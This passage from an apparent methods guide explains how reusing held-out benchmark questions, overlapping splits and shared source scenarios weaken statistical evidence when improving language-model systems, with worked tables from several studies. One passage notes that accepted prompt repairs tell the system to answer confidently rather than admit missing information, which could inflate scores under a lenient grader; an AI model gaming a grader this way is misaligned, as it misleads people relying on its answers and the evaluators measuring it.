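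This test was weak. At its planned power, it would have missed a true increase of 10 points more than half the time, and the interval includes both zero and 10. An increase of 1 point on 800 held-out prompts, with the same share of discordant pairs, would not have been significant either. But its interval would have run from about −2 to 4 points, so she could have reported that any increase was too small to matter.

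## Held-out sets that are reused or share source questions

The 80 held-out prompts in that row count as 80 pieces of evidence only if they are independent and the researcher used them for one decision. The number of items overstates the evidence if a study writes several items from one source question or checks many candidates on the same items.

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that uses the same held-out questions for several decisions. The program is meant to improve an AI system that answers questions about long chat histories. Each run draws 50 exploration questions and 100 held-out questions from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions. A language model reads the system's failures on the exploration questions and writes a repair, usually some extra instructions. If the repair helps on those questions, the program tests it on the held-out ones and accepts it unless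 accuracy falls. The next repair builds on the accepted one and is tested on the same 100 held-out questions.

### Five splits from one pool

Nakajima ran the program on five random splits. The "wrong to right" and "right to wrong" columns count the discordant pairs between the original and final systems.

| Split | Accepted repairs | Held-out accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Exact p |
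|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 74% → 82% | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 2 | 77% → 83% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 23 | 1 | 71% → 76% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 4 | 78% → 88% | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 101 | 6 | 78% → 79% | 7 | 6 | 1.000 |
| Pooled | 14 | | 43 | 13 | 0.00007 |

The average gain was 6 points, and 11% of the answers changed between right and wrong. If these are the true rates, an exact test on 100 questions has only about 33% power, so two significant splits out of five is roughly the expected number.

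The five sets of 100 questions overlap, but the pooled test treats them as 500 independent questions. Two random sets of 100 from a pool of 500 share 20 questions on average, and five sets together contain only about 336 different ones. If a question gives the same result every time it appears, the results of any two splits have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average across all five splits is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be if the splits were independent, so the 500 outcomes provide about as much information as 278 independent ones. The pooled p-value rises to roughly 0.003, which is still strong evidence of a gain.

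The overlap is therefore a smaller problem than everything else the splits have in common. All five runs of the repair program use the same benchmark, the same model to answer the questions and the same model to grade the answers. Nakajima points out, for example, that every accepted set of instructions tells the system to answer directly and not to say that it cannot find the information. If the grader favours confident answers, these instructions would inflate the gain in all five splits. Averaging over more random splits would make the estimate depend less on how the questions are split, but would not remove such an error.

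Nakajima also repeated the five runs with a different model writing the repairs. The gains on splits 5, 7 and 23 were within about a point of the original ones, and none of the new model's repairs passed on the other two splits. This is some evidence that the gains do not depend on which model writes the repairs, but the repeat used the same splits and so added no new questions.

For these reasons, Nakajima treats the pooled p-value as descriptive and bases the main claim on the consistent direction of the results. The tests were not preregistered, and Nakajima describes them as exploratory.

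### Choosing among candidates on the same questions

Testing several repairs on the same questions also raises the false positive rate. Suppose a useless repair changes 12 of the 100 answers, each equally likely to improve or get worse. It has a 1.9% chance of doing at least as well as the 10-to-2 result in split 7. With four such repairs and independent results, the chance that at least one does this well is 7.5%, and with ten it is 18%.

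A multiplicity correction can allow for this if the researcher fixes all the candidates in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the correction fails when earlier results influence later candidates. As with Sion's consumed test set, those later candidates are no longer being tested on fresh data.

Dwork and colleagues also show how to correct for reuse. If the held-out set is used only for k yes/no decisions, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of decisions, each leading to one final system. Correcting for 2^k tests therefore covers whichever system results. In Nakajima's program, the held-out questions influence later repairs only through decisions to accept or discard. Split 5 involved four such decisions, so there were 16 possible sequences, and multiplying its p-value by 16 gives about 0.10.

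That is a worst-case correction, and Nakajima gives a reason to think the real selection pressure was low. Of the 44 repairs the model wrote, one failed a code check and 27 failed on the exploration questions. The held-out test accepted 14 of the remaining 16, so it did little selecting and cannot have inflated the measured gains by much.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a repair works. The useless repair in the example would pass 61% of the time, because the program accepts ties and gains of a single question. In split 101, one repair gained 9 points on the held-out questions (13 improvements against 4 regressions), but the program went on accepting repairs that gained 0 or 1 point, and the final system was only 1 point better than the original. The 9-point result alone would have given p = 0.049. Nakajima reports the final figure because choosing the best intermediate one would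 be selecting on the outcome.

Nakajima acknowledges that the low rejection rate does not remove the problem in runs with several accepted repairs. Neither of the two significant splits is secure by itself. Split 5 passes a Bonferroni correction for the five splits, but its p-value does not account for the earlier decisions made on the same questions. Split 7 had only one decision made on its held-out questions, but it fails the correction.

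Nakajima proposes testing the final system on a third set that the program has never used. Each run left 350 of the 500 questions unused, so this set could have been drawn from them without writing new ones. A test on 350 questions has about 90% power to detect a 6-point gain. It would still use the same benchmark and grader as the earlier tests.

### How often reuse leads to false acceptances

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the problem on sets of 40 questions. The study repeatedly edited the instructions of small language models and kept every edit that raised the score. When no substantial improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, the study kept 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh questions, 72 to 100% of the kept edits did not help. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started.

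ZayxShawn's remedy is a betting test on the discordant pairs. The program starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each improvement and by 0.5 for each regression, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. This limits the false positive rate to 5% for each edit, even if the program checks the stake after every question. The test has less power than the two-sided exact test, because an edit needs at least eight improvements to pass instead of six. The 5% limit applies to a single edit chosen independently of the questions, so it does not cover the whole run.

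Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use the argument about decision histories to limit errors across a whole run. Their method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject and divides a 5% error rate among all possible histories. They compared it with other rules in 30 runs of a program that improves a classifier. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round and a fixed set of 2,000 test items. They counted an acceptance as false if the change did not help on 50,000 separate items.

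| Rule | Acceptances in 30 runs | False | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring candidate | about 390 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Test each candidate at 5% | about 190 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Bonferroni for all 1,600 possible tests | about 40 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | about 95 | 0 | 7.0 points |

Testing each candidate at 5% removed most of the false acceptances, although this rule does not correct for reuse. The more elaborate correction made a smaller difference. REUSE kept more power than Bonferroni's correction because it allocates more of the error rate to early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

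With 100 questions, such a guarantee would make repairs hard to accept. If the program tests one candidate at a time and half of each error allowance goes to the test, as in Sun and colleagues' analysis of power, the first repair needs at least eight improvements and no regressions to be accepted. A fourth repair, after three acceptances, needs 14 improvements and no regressions. Split 5 had only 12 discordant pairs in its final comparison. Retiring a test set after one use, as Sion did, avoids the correction but requires new questions for every decision.

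### Source questions on both sides of a split

A held-out set can share material with the exploration set even if it is used only once. Qiu found this problem in the first version of the study of mathematics problems described earlier. The study used one part of the data, the pilot, to predict how much scores would vary from sample to sample, then checked the predictions on a held-out part.

The problems come from 250 templates, which are based on 100 original questions at up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu first split the templates into a pilot and a held-out pool separately within each level. No template was in both, but the easy version of a question could be in the pilot while a harder version was in the held-out pool. Across 20 random splits, the pilot contained templates from 32 to 37 original questions, and 28 to 37 of those questions also appeared in the held-out pool.

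Qiu then assigned each original question, with all its templates, to one side and repeated the analysis on the same answers. In the table, ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if problems from the same source are no more alike than other problems and 1 if they always give the same result. Coverage is how often a nominal 95% interval, widened to allow for shared templates, contained the true score.

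| | Split within difficulty level | Split by original question |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions on both sides | 28–37 | 0 |
| Original questions in the pilot | 32–37 | 15 |
| ρ, success on a single attempt | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| ρ, at least one success in 16 attempts | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Coverage for 16 attempts, 20 templates | 87% | 85% |
| Coverage for 16 attempts, 10 templates | 80% | 76% |

The main results, for single attempts, hardly changed. The results for 16 attempts got worse, but Qiu cautions that leakage may not explain all of the change, because the new pilot also had fewer than half as many original questions. A clean pilot with 24 questions again gave a ρ of 0.42, and its coverage was slightly better than with the leak, at 88% and 82%, so the smaller number of questions could explain the whole drop. The estimates of ρ for 16 attempts were also very noisy, ranging from 0.00 to 0.61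 across the clean splits.

Here, the leak affected predictions about the variability of scores. It would be more serious in a study that looks for patterns in one part of the data and confirms them in the other.

### Effective sample size

Shared sources also reduce the power of a confirmation set. If n items come in groups of m and have an intraclass correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent items:

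$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is called the design effect. The calculation for Nakajima's overlapping splits used the same formula, with m = 5 and ρ = 0.2.

Suppose the 100 prompts in the running example are four variants each of 25 scenarios, and the 80 held-out prompts are all the variants of 20 of those scenarios. The effective sample size of the held-out set is then 80/(1 + 3ρ). The last column of the table gives the power for an effect that 80 independent prompts would detect 80% of the time.

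| ρ | Effective number of prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.037 | 72 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 43% |
| 0.74 | 25 | 35% |
| 1 | 20 | 29% |

Qiu measured a ρ of 0.74 for mathematics problems from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Both figures are for the scores of single systems, but the researcher needs ρ for the difference between her two conditions. That ρ could be lower, because the comparison cancels out each scenario's difficulty. It could also be high, if the added sentence affects the model only in certain scenarios.

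Her exploration set contains only five scenarios, too few to estimate ρ well. With six source questions, Qiu's predictions of the increase in random variation were between 38% too low and 20% too high in most splits. Earlier results on the same prompts can improve such predictions. For the programming tasks, the results of three earlier systems predicted the increase for a typical new system with a median error of 1%.

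### Splitting by scenario

If the researcher assigned the 100 prompts to the two sets individually, about 15 of the 25 scenarios would have variants in both sets, and about half of the held-out prompts would share a scenario with one of the 20 she had read. If she noticed a pattern because of a few unusual scenarios, other variants of those scenarios would partly reproduce it in the held-out set. With ρ = 0.74, roughly 30% of the chance error in the exploration estimate would carry over to the held-out estimate. If the exploration estimate were 20 points too high by chance, the held-out estimate would be about 6 points too high on average, which is more than the 5-point standard error calculated by treating the prompts as independent and assuming that 20% of the pairs were discordant.

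She should therefore put all four variants of a scenario in the same set. With ρ = 0.74, this reduces the confirmation test's power only from 39% to 35%, because the held-out prompts come from 20 scenarios instead of nearly all 25. The effect on the exploration set is larger, because its 20 prompts come from five scenarios instead of about 15. Its effective size falls from about 14 to 6, so she is less likely to pick the right pattern.

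Most of the loss of power comes from having so few scenarios. Writing eight variants of each held-out scenario instead of four would double the number of prompts but raise the power only from 35% to 36%. Using 80 prompts, two variants of each of 40 scenarios, would raise it to 57%.

The analysis also has to treat the scenario as the unit. An ordinary McNemar test on the 80 prompts would give too many false positives if variants of the same scenario tend to agree. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group, but they are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports false positive rates of 8 to 12%, instead of 5%, with 11 to 20 groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage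 at every sample size. Resampling whole groups helps but does not fully solve the problem. With ten templates, it gave Qiu's nominal 95% intervals for single attempts 85% coverage, compared with 51% when the analysis ignored the templates.

For a yes/no test with 20 scenarios, one simple option is to average the differences within each scenario and apply the sign-flipping test for graded scores to those averages. The minimum of six then applies to scenarios rather than prompts, so six discordant prompts from two scenarios would not be enough.

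The effective sample size is useful for planning, but Kaur warns against using it to calculate an exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual number of prompts alongside one from a model that accounts for the clustering. For example, if the behaviour never occurs in the 80 prompts, the exact upper limit is 3.7%. If the four variants of each scenario always agree, the limit rises to 13.9%, the same as for 20 prompts.
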